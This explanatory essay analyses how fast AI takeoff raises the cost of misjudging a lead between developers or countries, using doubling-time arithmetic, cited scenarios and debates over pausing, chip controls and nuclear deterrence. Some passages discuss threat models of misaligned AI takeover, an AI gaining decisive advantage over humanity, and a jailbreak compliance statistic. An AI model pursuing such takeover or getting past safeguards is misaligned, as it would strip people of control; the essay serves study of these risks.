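# How fast takeoff raises the cost of misjudging an AI lead

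## What an AI leader has to judge, and the two ways to get it wrong

The company or country with the most capable AI systems has to decide how fast to keep improving them. It can press ahead at full speed, or hold back for a time to test its existing systems and work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intended. Holding back risks little if the nearest rival is far behind, but a close rival may overtake it. So the leader has to judge how far ahead it is, usually without a clear view of the rival's unreleased work, and it can overestimate or underestimate its lead.

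### Who leads, and by what

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete to have the best model, and the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe them as trading places on the leaderboards every month. The United States also competes with China, and American officials call this second contest a race. The White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

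A company's lead and its country's lead can differ in size. A company may be a few weeks ahead of a domestic competitor while both are much further ahead of anyone abroad. If that company slows down alone, it draws on its own small lead. If its government makes every domestic company slow down together, their order stays the same and the country draws on the national lead instead. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt includes this difference in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which allows two to nine months of lead for a leading company acting alone and one to three years where the US government secures the time.

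A lead, in either contest, is the time the follower would need, at its own pace, to reach the capability the leader has today. It is different from the capability gap, which is how much more capable the leader's AI is at one moment. If the leader stops improving its systems and the follower keeps its pace, the follower catches up in exactly the length of the lead. If the leader instead slows to half the follower's pace, catching up takes twice as long. Authors use different units. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, measures the follower's lag in months of full-speed progress.

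The follower's "own pace" is an awkward part of the definition because it depends partly on the leader. Advances spread to followers through publication, copying, hiring and theft, a process known as diffusion. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson think o1's release itself revealed the most useful fact, that the approach worked. They also cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which they collected in more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

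A follower that relies on copying the leader has less to copy once the leader stops advancing. A follower that does its own research is barely affected, so in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that relies little on diffusion erases a lead faster. A leader may therefore have quite different amounts of time against two rivals that look equally far behind.

### Why a leader would spend part of its lead

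In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that extra time has only recently become worth having. He says the models of 2023 were too weak for people to learn much from them about the dangers of capable AI, whereas people can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers used it for alignment. He calls this pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier capability advances, without necessarily stopping, so that safety work can keep up.

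*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) illustrates the tradeoff between speed and safety with figures from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development. In the group's worked example, the most dangerous stretch of AI progress lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the probability would fall to about 40 percent. The country would still stay ahead of its rival, because its lead allows about a year of delay. The paper warns that these figures are judgments and not estimates, but they show how much some people think a country could reduce the risk by using its lead to slow down.

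More computing power is a poor substitute for the time. The same paper assumes that safety research has diminishing returns, with the speed of learning equal to one half plus half the square root of the multiple by which the safety share of computing power grows. Moving all of a developer's computing power into safety research multiplies that share by 20 but speeds up learning only about 2.7 times. During a pause, learning runs at a little over twice its usual speed if the power that had gone to capability research goes to safety research, but at half its usual speed if everything goes to serving customers. In the second case, a leader could give up months of its lead while learning more slowly than it did before the pause.

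Anthropic has begun to use up some of its own lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the company's plans, describes a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also says Anthropic has at many points given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

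Yet the same company has explained why it will not slow down in all circumstances. Its safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, until it rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the main justification: a company that slowed down while others did not would fall behind, and less responsible developers could take the lead. A company can consistently hold both positions only if it knows roughly how long it can delay without losing its lead.

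Others who want more caution also need a good estimate of the lead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is nowhere near that long. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) would therefore seek an international agreement first and, if that failed, develop AI as slowly as possible without losing to China. How slow that could be depends on the length of the lead.

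A single company has even less room for error. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company whose rivals will overtake it within one to twelve months. The company pauses once its AI can do both AI research and safety research, and uses most of its lead on the pause. It saves the rest for the AI systems that then take over the work, because they will also need time to proceed safely. Even so, the summary calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of the plan.

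### Takeoff and the number of contenders

The leader also has to judge how fast takeoff will be. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could make takeoff fast because each improvement helps produce the next. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark pictures the full form as each version of the company's model, Claude, building the next "without human involvement". Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the process was starting to happen across the industry.

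The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the book, sets out the simple formula at its centre:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the AI itself begins to supply most of it. After that, every improvement adds to the effort that goes into the next one.

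Grace illustrates how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster to use, its staff would save about 0.05 percent of their working hours, because they spend perhaps half a percent of those hours searching. Google's next improvement would come only very slightly sooner. A product that did most of the staff's work could speed up the next improvement much more.

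Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three classes, with different cutoffs from those above. In the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. Grace doubts the argument, and thinks its weakest step is the claim that AI would get from human level to the crossover within minutes to years. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom Grace cites, objects that slower processes would soon hold up faster thinking.

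The classes matter to a leader because, according to Bostrom, the length of the takeoff affects how many projects are likely to be in contention. If the takeoff is fast, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins, so it will have no close competitor during that time. If the takeoff is slow, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. A moderate takeoff could lead to either outcome.

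The reasoning is based on how far rivals lagged in past technology races. Bostrom lists six between the United States and the Soviet Union, with gaps between first and second ranging from about one month, for human spaceflight, to about 60 months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Such gaps are longer than a takeoff of hours or days and shorter than one of decades. The inference is weaker if a takeoff of several months counts as fast, because a rival four months behind could start its own takeoff before the leader had finished.

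One project can also end up far ahead of another even if their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines a takeoff of one year, in which AI needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to become vastly superhuman. A leader six months ahead would finish three months before its follower reached the crossover. Bostrom concludes that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

That term means a superiority large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose to. Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* quotes Bostrom's definition, a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Sotala considers an AI system that gains such an advantage over humanity, and argues that a hard (or fast) takeoff would be enough to produce it but is not necessary. A modest edge in one field where attack is easier than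 defence, such as biological weapons, might also be enough.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead in AI would be worth nearly this much. They see no point at which the race is won for good, since weapons and software have tended to spread, and they point out that many of China's nuclear weapons are not on networks an AI could easily attack. They take only one route to a durable lead seriously, recursive self-improvement, and they think it works only if growth is exponential. Otherwise, competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. They expect limits in hardware and electricity to prevent exponential growth. But the belief that a lead would be decisive can do harm whether or not it is true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut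 corners, and could push officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

### The two errors

Suppose a leader overestimates its lead, believing it is nine months ahead when it is really only three. It stops for six months of safety work. The follower draws level after three months, and the leader is three months behind when it starts again.

In the reverse case, a leader is nine months ahead but believes it is only three months ahead, so it tests for two months and moves on. By underestimating its lead, it skips up to seven months of safety work that it could have done while still ahead.

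The Allies made the second kind of error during World War II. They wrongly believed that Germany might be close to an atomic bomb, and Bostrom thinks they would probably not have built their own so quickly otherwise. An AI developer can likewise rush because it overestimates a competitor's progress.

Neither error necessarily leads to disaster. A leader that overestimates its lead may race anyway, and the harm in being overtaken depends on who overtakes it. One option in the roadmap for a responsible company is to let rivals pass on purpose, so that the company can put everything into safety research and hand over the results. The table shows the risks of each error under each kind of takeoff.

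| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead overestimated** | The leader slows too much, and over some years a less careful rival draws level and passes it. | The leader slows too much, and a less careful rival passes it and may soon be out of reach. |
| **Lead underestimated** | The leader skips safety work it had time for and puts flawed systems into wide use over some years. | The leader skips safety work it had time for and may have vastly superhuman systems before it finds their flaws. |

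People already disagree about which mistake is worse. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said the country must accept imperfect alignment because it is a smaller risk than moving too slowly. Arbel and Tokson answer that a race produces more brittle systems and that racing to superintelligence before anyone can align it would be reckless.

The claim is that the faster AI capability compounds, the more harm a mistake of a given size about the lead does. Its defenders apply it both to a leader that slows too much and loses its place and to one that races unnecessarily into unsafe systems. Whether a slow takeoff is any safer in this respect depends on whether the leader would notice its mistake and change course in time to make a difference.

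## How compounding turns a small lead into a large gap

The faster AI improves, the larger the capability gap a given lead produces. A follower three months behind has AI nearly as good as the leader's when progress is slow, but can have a much weaker system when progress is fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists among the dangers of recursive self-improvement that it would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all contest more likely.

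The following examples use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of anyone's lead or of how fast AI will improve.

### From months to multiples

Suppose the leader and the follower move along the same growth curve, with the follower L months behind. The follower then has the capability today that the leader had L months ago. If capability doubles every D months, the leader has gone through L/D doublings since then, and each one multiplied its capability by two. So:

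Capability gap = 2^(L/D)

If capability doubles every 12 months, a six-month lead is half a doubling, so the leader's AI is 1.41 times as capable as the follower's. A three-month lead is a quarter of a doubling, which makes the leader's AI 1.19 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same leads are six and three doublings, which make the leader's AI 64 and 8 times as capable.

A thousandfold rise in capability takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years in a slow takeoff with yearly doublings or ten months in a fast one with monthly doublings. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.41 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, 2 times if it doubles every six months, and 4 times if it doubles every three. For a given lead time, halving the doubling time squares this ratio. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion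 be* estimates that one input to AI, effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), has recently grown about tenfold a year. That is faster than doubling every year but slower than doubling every month.

The lead, measured in time, stays the same in all of these cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, explains this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but they are still three seconds apart when they reach the highway. A leader that measured its lead only in time would see no change while its AI pulled further ahead of the follower's.

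### What each error costs

Suppose a leader believes it is six months ahead but is really three months ahead. It pauses for five months of safety work, expecting to still be a month ahead when it restarts. The follower catches up after three months and is two months ahead when the pause ends. The follower's AI is then 1.12 times as capable as the leader's if capability doubles every year, and four times as capable if it doubles every month.

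If AI capability doubles every month, the leader expected to restart after the pause with AI twice as capable as the follower's, but it restarts with AI a quarter as capable, which is worse by a factor of eight. If capability doubles every year, the same mistake changes the ratio by a factor of 1.19. In general, misjudging the lead by e months changes the final ratio by a factor of 2^(e/D), where D is the doubling time in months, however long the pause lasts. The same mistake therefore has a larger effect when takeoff is faster.

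A leader might instead be six months ahead but believe it is only three months ahead. To keep the same one-month margin, it pauses for two months when it could have paused for five, and so loses three months of safety work. If its AI's capability doubles every year, three months is a quarter of a doubling, so the systems it builds without that work are about 19 percent more capable than the ones it was studying. If capability doubles every month, three months is three doublings, and the systems are eight times as capable.

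This leader is in no danger of being overtaken, because it restarts four months ahead, which is a 16-fold gap in capability if capability doubles monthly. Its mistake reduces safety instead. The number of doublings is only a rough guide to how much, because an eightfold rise in capability need not make a system eight times as dangerous.

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the risk of catastrophe directly. In its illustrative scenario, safety research builds up knowledge at a steady monthly rate, and that knowledge lowers the risk at every later level of capability. At the model's usual rate of research, three more months lower that later risk by about 23 percent, whether takeoff is fast or slow. But a developer in a fast takeoff reaches each level of capability after fewer months of research, so more risk remains for the extra three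 months to reduce. On these assumptions, underestimating a lead does more harm when takeoff is faster, though the harm does not multiply with each doubling as the capability gap does.

### Growth that itself speeds up

A constant doubling time may be the wrong picture of takeoff. If better AI makes the next improvement come sooner, the doubling time shrinks as capability rises. Researchers often model this with an equation that Ord examines at length:

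Rate of change of C = k × C^r

Here C is capability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same. If r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means that the curve climbs towards a vertical line at some date T. With r equal to 2 and k equal to 1, the solution is simple:

C = 1/(T − t)

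On this curve, each doubling takes half the time remaining before T, so it takes six months when T is a year away and about two weeks when T is a month away. Ord recounts that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. In his model, once AI does the research that makes computers faster, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If one doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and computer speed reaches infinity at the end of the fourth year.

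To find the gap, put the follower on the same curve L months behind. When the leader has T − t months left, the follower has T − t + L. Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives:

Capability gap = 1 + L/(T − t)

A year before T, a six-month lead gives a gap of 1.5 and a three-month lead gives a gap of 1.25. A month before T, the same leads give gaps of 7 and 4. Misjudging the lead by three months is therefore much more serious a month before T, when it changes the gap by 3, than a year before, when it changes the gap by 0.25.

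A leader that overestimates its lead can fall further behind the closer it is to T when it pauses. Consider a leader that is three months ahead, thinks it is six months ahead, and pauses for five months. If it pauses a year before it would have reached T, the follower's AI ends up 1.2 times as capable as the leader's. If it pauses three months before, the follower's AI ends up three times as capable. If it pauses one month before, the follower is four months from T and reaches it while the leader is still paused.

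On such a curve, a six-month lead amounts to a sevenfold gap when the leader is one month from T. Using the leader's current speed to calculate the gap would overstate it. The leader's next doubling takes half a month, and if every doubling had taken that long, a six-month lead would mean a 4,096-fold gap. The actual gap is smaller because the leader covered most of the ground between the follower's position and its own when progress was much slower.

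Nobody expects capability to become infinite, so growth must depart from the curve before T. The most commonly discussed limit is a ceiling on how intelligent AI can become. Ord finds another limit particularly likely, a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. A round might last seconds if the AI is rewriting the software around a model, months if it is designing a better way to train one, and decades if it needs a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the length of a round falls towards zero fast enough. Otherwise, it can still grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite.

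Ord sketches how a fast takeoff might go. Capability first doubles at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over the work. Once the rounds of improvement cannot get any shorter, growth continues at a much faster exponential rate, and it finally levels off near some ceiling. For two developers a fixed number of months apart, the capability gap would be steady at first, widen during the acceleration and stay at its widest during the fast exponential. It would then close, because the follower would still be improving after the leader had reached the ceiling. Misjudging the lead would therefore do the most harm during the limited period when the gap is widest. Whether the gap closes in time to help the follower depends on what the leader does with its advantage before then.

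Capability in Gan's scenario accelerates in the same way but stays finite. Gan measures it on an index from 0, where AI can automate the engineering of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, with about 15 months for the first half and about three for the second. A follower three months behind on the same path would be at only about 0.5 when the leader reached 1.

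Real progress also comes in steps, since developers train and release one model after another. Suppose each new model takes six months and the follower is three months behind. For three months the leader has a model one generation better, and for the next three the two are level. Someone who compared them only in the level months would conclude there was no lead. The smooth formula gives the average position, which is less useful to a leader that has to decide in a particular month.

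### When a gap becomes decisive

A large gap matters most if it lets the leader dominate its rivals. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a tenfold gap is enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Ten is two multiplied by itself about 3.3 times, so the leader needs to be 3.3 doublings ahead. That takes a lead of 40 months with yearly doubling and 3.3 months with monthly doubling. For a threshold of R, the general rule is:

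Lead needed = D × log2(R)

On the accelerating curve, the lead needed is nine times the time left before T, so it shrinks from nine years when T is a year away to nine months when T is a month away.

| How both sides grow | Gap from a 3-month lead | Gap from a 6-month lead | Lead needed for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 12 months | 1.19 | 1.41 | 40 months |
| Doubling every month | 8 | 64 | 3.3 months |
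| Accelerating, 12 months before T | 1.25 | 1.5 | 108 months |
| Accelerating, 1 month before T | 4 | 7 | 9 months |

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, makes a historical argument with the same structure. Using the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 percent of the time, Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world in 1910. If so, a lead of roughly 30 years was enough for one country to take on everyone else during the industrial era. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects the AI era to resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo infers that a lead of about four months to three years would then be enough.

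Like the formula, the comparison implies that if progress runs ten times as fast, a leader needs a tenth of the time to build up the same advantage. It has obvious weaknesses, since nobody can test how a country would rate against the world of three decades earlier, and no country has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others.

Ten is an arbitrary threshold, and the right number depends on how large the leader is at the start. Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another part of the reading group on Bostrom's book, discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One objected that this was too strict because a project might need to overpower only the world's armies, not its whole economy. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold rise would leave the team smaller than the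 world's militaries. A 10,000-fold gap is 13.3 doublings, so a leader that doubles every month would need to be more than a year ahead. A country that already has a large economy and army would need a much smaller gap.

Wherever the threshold lies, misjudging the lead does the most damage when the true lead is close to it. With monthly doubling and a tenfold threshold, a leader that is three months ahead has an eightfold gap and cannot yet dominate its rival. If it believes it is six months ahead, it thinks it has a 64-fold gap and a secure position. A leader that is 12 months ahead but believes it is 15 months ahead has also misjudged its lead by three months, but its true gap is over 4,000-fold, so it is well past the threshold either way.

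If capability doubles every year, dominance takes a lead of 40 months. Confusing a three-month lead with a six-month one does not change who can dominate whom, because both are far too short. Confusing a 39-month lead with a 42-month one does, even though the difference in capability is only 19 percent. Small mistakes can therefore still matter in a slow takeoff, but only near a threshold far beyond the two to nine months that Greenblatt allows a leading company. If capability doubles every month, the threshold falls within that range.

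Even faster growth would move the threshold below the range. If capability doubled four times a month, a lead of 25 days would give a tenfold gap, and a leader three months ahead could mistake its lead for six months and remain dominant, provided it kept going. But if the mistake led it to pause for five months, the follower would end up two months ahead, with AI 256 times as capable. The lead to compare with the threshold is the one left after the pause, and a leader that overestimates its current lead will overestimate that one too.

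### Where the formula misleads

The claim that speed makes a mistake more harmful depends on the size of the gap mattering, so it fails if any lead at all is decisive. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. It imagines that America has the bomb and knows Russia will have one next year, so America can use its advantage now or lose it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar belief among those who favour racing, that at some level of capability AI will give its owner a decisive advantage over anyone even one level behind.

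If only the order matters, and not the size of the lead, a leader that pauses too long and loses first place would lose everything. A leader that misjudged its lead but stayed in front would lose nothing strategically. Faster takeoff would not make either outcome worse. Time could still matter, because the leader would need long enough to use its advantage before the follower caught up. But if that took two months, the leader would need a two-month lead no matter how fast capability compounded.

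The formula also assumes that both sides follow the same growth curve. If the leader's capability doubles every month and the follower's every two months, a gap of 8 represents three months of progress for the leader and six for the follower. The formula gives the right gap only if L and D describe the same developer, so L must be three months if D is the leader's doubling time, or six months if D is the follower's. The gap also doubles every two months as long as both sides maintain these rates.

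Two projects can start with the same size and growth rate and still grow very differently later, so a rival comparing only those measures at the start could not tell them apart. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace models two projects that each start at a tenth of the size of the world economy and initially grow at the same pace. One supplies all the inputs to its own improvement, while the other at first gets most of its improvement from the rest of the world. The self-sufficient project takes off much sooner and more abruptly.

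RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) finds a similar split in simulations of economic competition over artificial general intelligence. In many of them, the spread of technology and the difficulty of moving capital shrink an early lead until the two sides converge. In others, feedback passes a critical level and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. This can happen without recursive self-improvement, for example when a company uses its profits to build infrastructure that its rivals cannot match. A leader could therefore know exactly how far ahead it is and still misjudge its position, because it does not know whether its lead will grow or fade. RAND warns against both overreacting to a lead that will not last and missing the conditions under which one becomes permanent.

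Diffusion complicates the picture even between two fixed positions. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which it calls the calendar lag, from how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped. On a shared exponential curve the two are equal. They come apart when the follower relies on diffusion, which fades as the gap closes. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed and it was keeping pace before the leader stopped, then:

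Catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research, both at the moment the leader stops. With almost no diffusion, the time the follower needs to catch up is close to the length of the lead. If u is about 4, catching up takes about twice as long as the lead, so a follower six months behind needs about a year.

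The follower can also be faster than its lag suggests. In the paper's accelerating scenario, a follower six months behind that learns nothing from the leader but has equal computing power catches up in 4.4 months, because it has more computing power than the leader had at the same stage. A leader that knew its rival was exactly six months behind, and assumed it could pause for six months, would therefore underestimate its lead by half if the follower relied on diffusion, and overestimate it by more than a month if the follower had equal computing power. In his review, Kokotajlo adds that a lead in time shrinks as takeoff speeds up if both sides draw on the same public progress.

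Even on a shared curve, the size of the gap depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are a logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in rating and exponentially in strength. A player rated 2,400 has a rating 1.2 times that of a player rated 2,000, but ten times the strength, since the odds of winning are ten to one. Likewise, an AI system that succeeds at 99.9 percent of tasks goes ten times as long between failures as one that succeeds at 99 percent. A tenfold gap could be overwhelming or barely noticeable, depending on what the index measures.

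None of these scales measures power. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If so, a country whose AI was 64 times as capable as its rival's might design better drones and still have fewer of them, because turning designs into weapons takes factories and months of production. Software could then improve quickly while anything that decides a war improved slowly, and the longer doubling time would matter to a military rival.

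## The case for guarding even a small lead

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI think slowing too much is the worse of the two mistakes. Their argument has four premises. AI progress may compound quickly. A leader may turn better AI into military or economic dominance before its rivals can respond. A country that falls behind may never catch up. And the rival that overtakes it may be less careful or less benign. If all four hold, a leader that overestimates its lead and slows down could permanently lose that lead to a worse successor.

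Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than any human, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He warns that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches capable people at every kind of mental work. He also thinks a dictator who won the AI race could stay in power indefinitely, because robot soldiers and police would never join a coup or a rebellion.

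On this argument, even people who worry that racing will cause a catastrophe have a reason to protect the lead. If the leader's pause only lets a less careful rival build the same system first, the world still faces the danger, but with a less careful developer in charge. Aschenbrenner thinks China could steal an automated AI researcher, take fewer precautions than the United States and reach superintelligence sooner.

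That answer depends on the rival being less careful. Racing can do permanent harm too, since people might never regain control of a misaligned superintelligence. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It adds that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show weaker protection against misuse, but they give little evidence of which country's developers would be more likely to lose control of a far more capable system.

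### How Anthropic would lengthen the lead

Anthropic published *2028* four months before Amodei called for pacing. The company estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and thinks the right policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It bases this view mainly on computing power. According to an analysis it cites, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. More computing power lets developers run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI systems that do research will speed up this process. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in chips to compound into a lasting advantage in AI.

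The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, and China cannot match a new American model until 2029 or 2030. In the other, China is only a few months behind, which Anthropic counts as neck and neck. China then makes up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster, and the democracies get no security advantage from developing the technology first. On this account, a lead of a few months is worth little in itself, but it is worth guarding because it can still grow.

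Anthropic proposes three policies:

- closing the loopholes through which Chinese companies obtain American chips and chipmaking equipment, including smuggling and the use of data centres abroad
- stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones
- promoting American AI in other countries

The first two lengthen the lead by slowing the follower, so the leader does not have to skip safety work. A country can therefore guard its lead without racing, and may gain time to slow down.

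The policies also have drawbacks. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding warns that tighter chip controls could speed up China's development of its own chips and undermine cooperation on safety. Those drawbacks matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to affect national power, as Ding thinks it may. He also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer.

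### Keeping a lead and spending it

The leader in AI development may want to save its lead so that it can use the time for safety work when the danger is greatest, or it may refuse to give up any of its lead. Defenders of the American lead often fail to distinguish between these two positions.

Aschenbrenner wants a lead large enough to "cash in" part of it if necessary, for example by delaying six months during an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that recursive self-improvement might produce. After such a delay, a country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would be four months behind. Aschenbrenner expects the country with the shorter lead to race instead, with no margin for safety. In his view, mistaking a two-month lead for a two-year one would be a terrible error.

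He would pause when capability is compounding fastest, so the pause would give up large gains. An earlier pause would give up less, but researchers would have only weaker systems to study.

Critics of the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026 mostly argued against giving up any of the US lead. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump responded, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and said he wanted to keep the United States ahead of China. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) objected that slowing AI worldwide would mean "ceding the American edge".

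In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sees two ways for a country to win: it can reach superintelligence first, or it can supply the open-weight models, free for anyone to download and modify, that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. The plan would require every model to have an owner who could withdraw it if something went wrong, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months.

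The charge that a slowdown would help China applies best if only American companies slow down. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media made the opposite charge, calling the slowdown proposals an American strategy to contain China.

These objections apply to a long lead as much as to a short one. That isn't a problem for Trump, who calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, says he would support a company that slowed down because its own models frightened it, but he opposes new rules that would bind its competitors. Anyone who accepts the danger but refuses to give up any of the lead for safety work has to explain what the lead is for. A leading developer with that policy will never pause for too long, but it will skip the same safety work whether it is two months or two years ahead.

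A lead might also help in negotiations. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion, likewise thinks China is more likely to cooperate on safety if American AI is comfortably ahead.

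### From better AI to a stronger military

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the coalition in numbers, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two to three years. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's.

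Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if takeoff is rapid, but the Gulf War gives this claim little support. For a three-month lead to match the 20 to 30 year technological lead in that war, military technology would have to advance 80 to 120 times as fast as it used to. For this claim, he relies on weapons that need less manufacturing, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small swarms of drones that threaten its leaders, and engineered diseases.

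Smith describes how hacking could give a country power without open war. If China had much better AI than the United States, it could break into American banks and erase people's savings. The United States could not hack back, because China's better AI would also be defending China, and it would be very unlikely to respond with nuclear missiles.

A nuclear-armed rival would be harder for the leader to control. Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare in 2025, think the first country with AGI might be able to win a conventional war against all the others. They see the main obstacle as the second strike, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that nothing like a second strike restrains a race to AGI, but this finding depends on its assumption that the winner will dominate everyone else in every domain.

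### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why that assumption may be wrong. An attacker could prevent a rival's second strike only by destroying the rival's whole arsenal at once, disabling the networks that carry its orders, or intercepting the missiles that survived, and AI might help with all three.

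Submarines are the hardest targets because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar hardly works through seawater, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could make victory meaningless.

An attacker's small chances of failure add up across an arsenal. Suppose a country has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only about a one in three chance of destroying them all. The chances might not be independent, since one breakthrough in sensing could expose every submarine at once, and one good decoy design could protect many launchers.

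Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's account of where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and stake everything on it. Defenders can cheaply add to the doubt by hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers and playing submarine recordings underwater.

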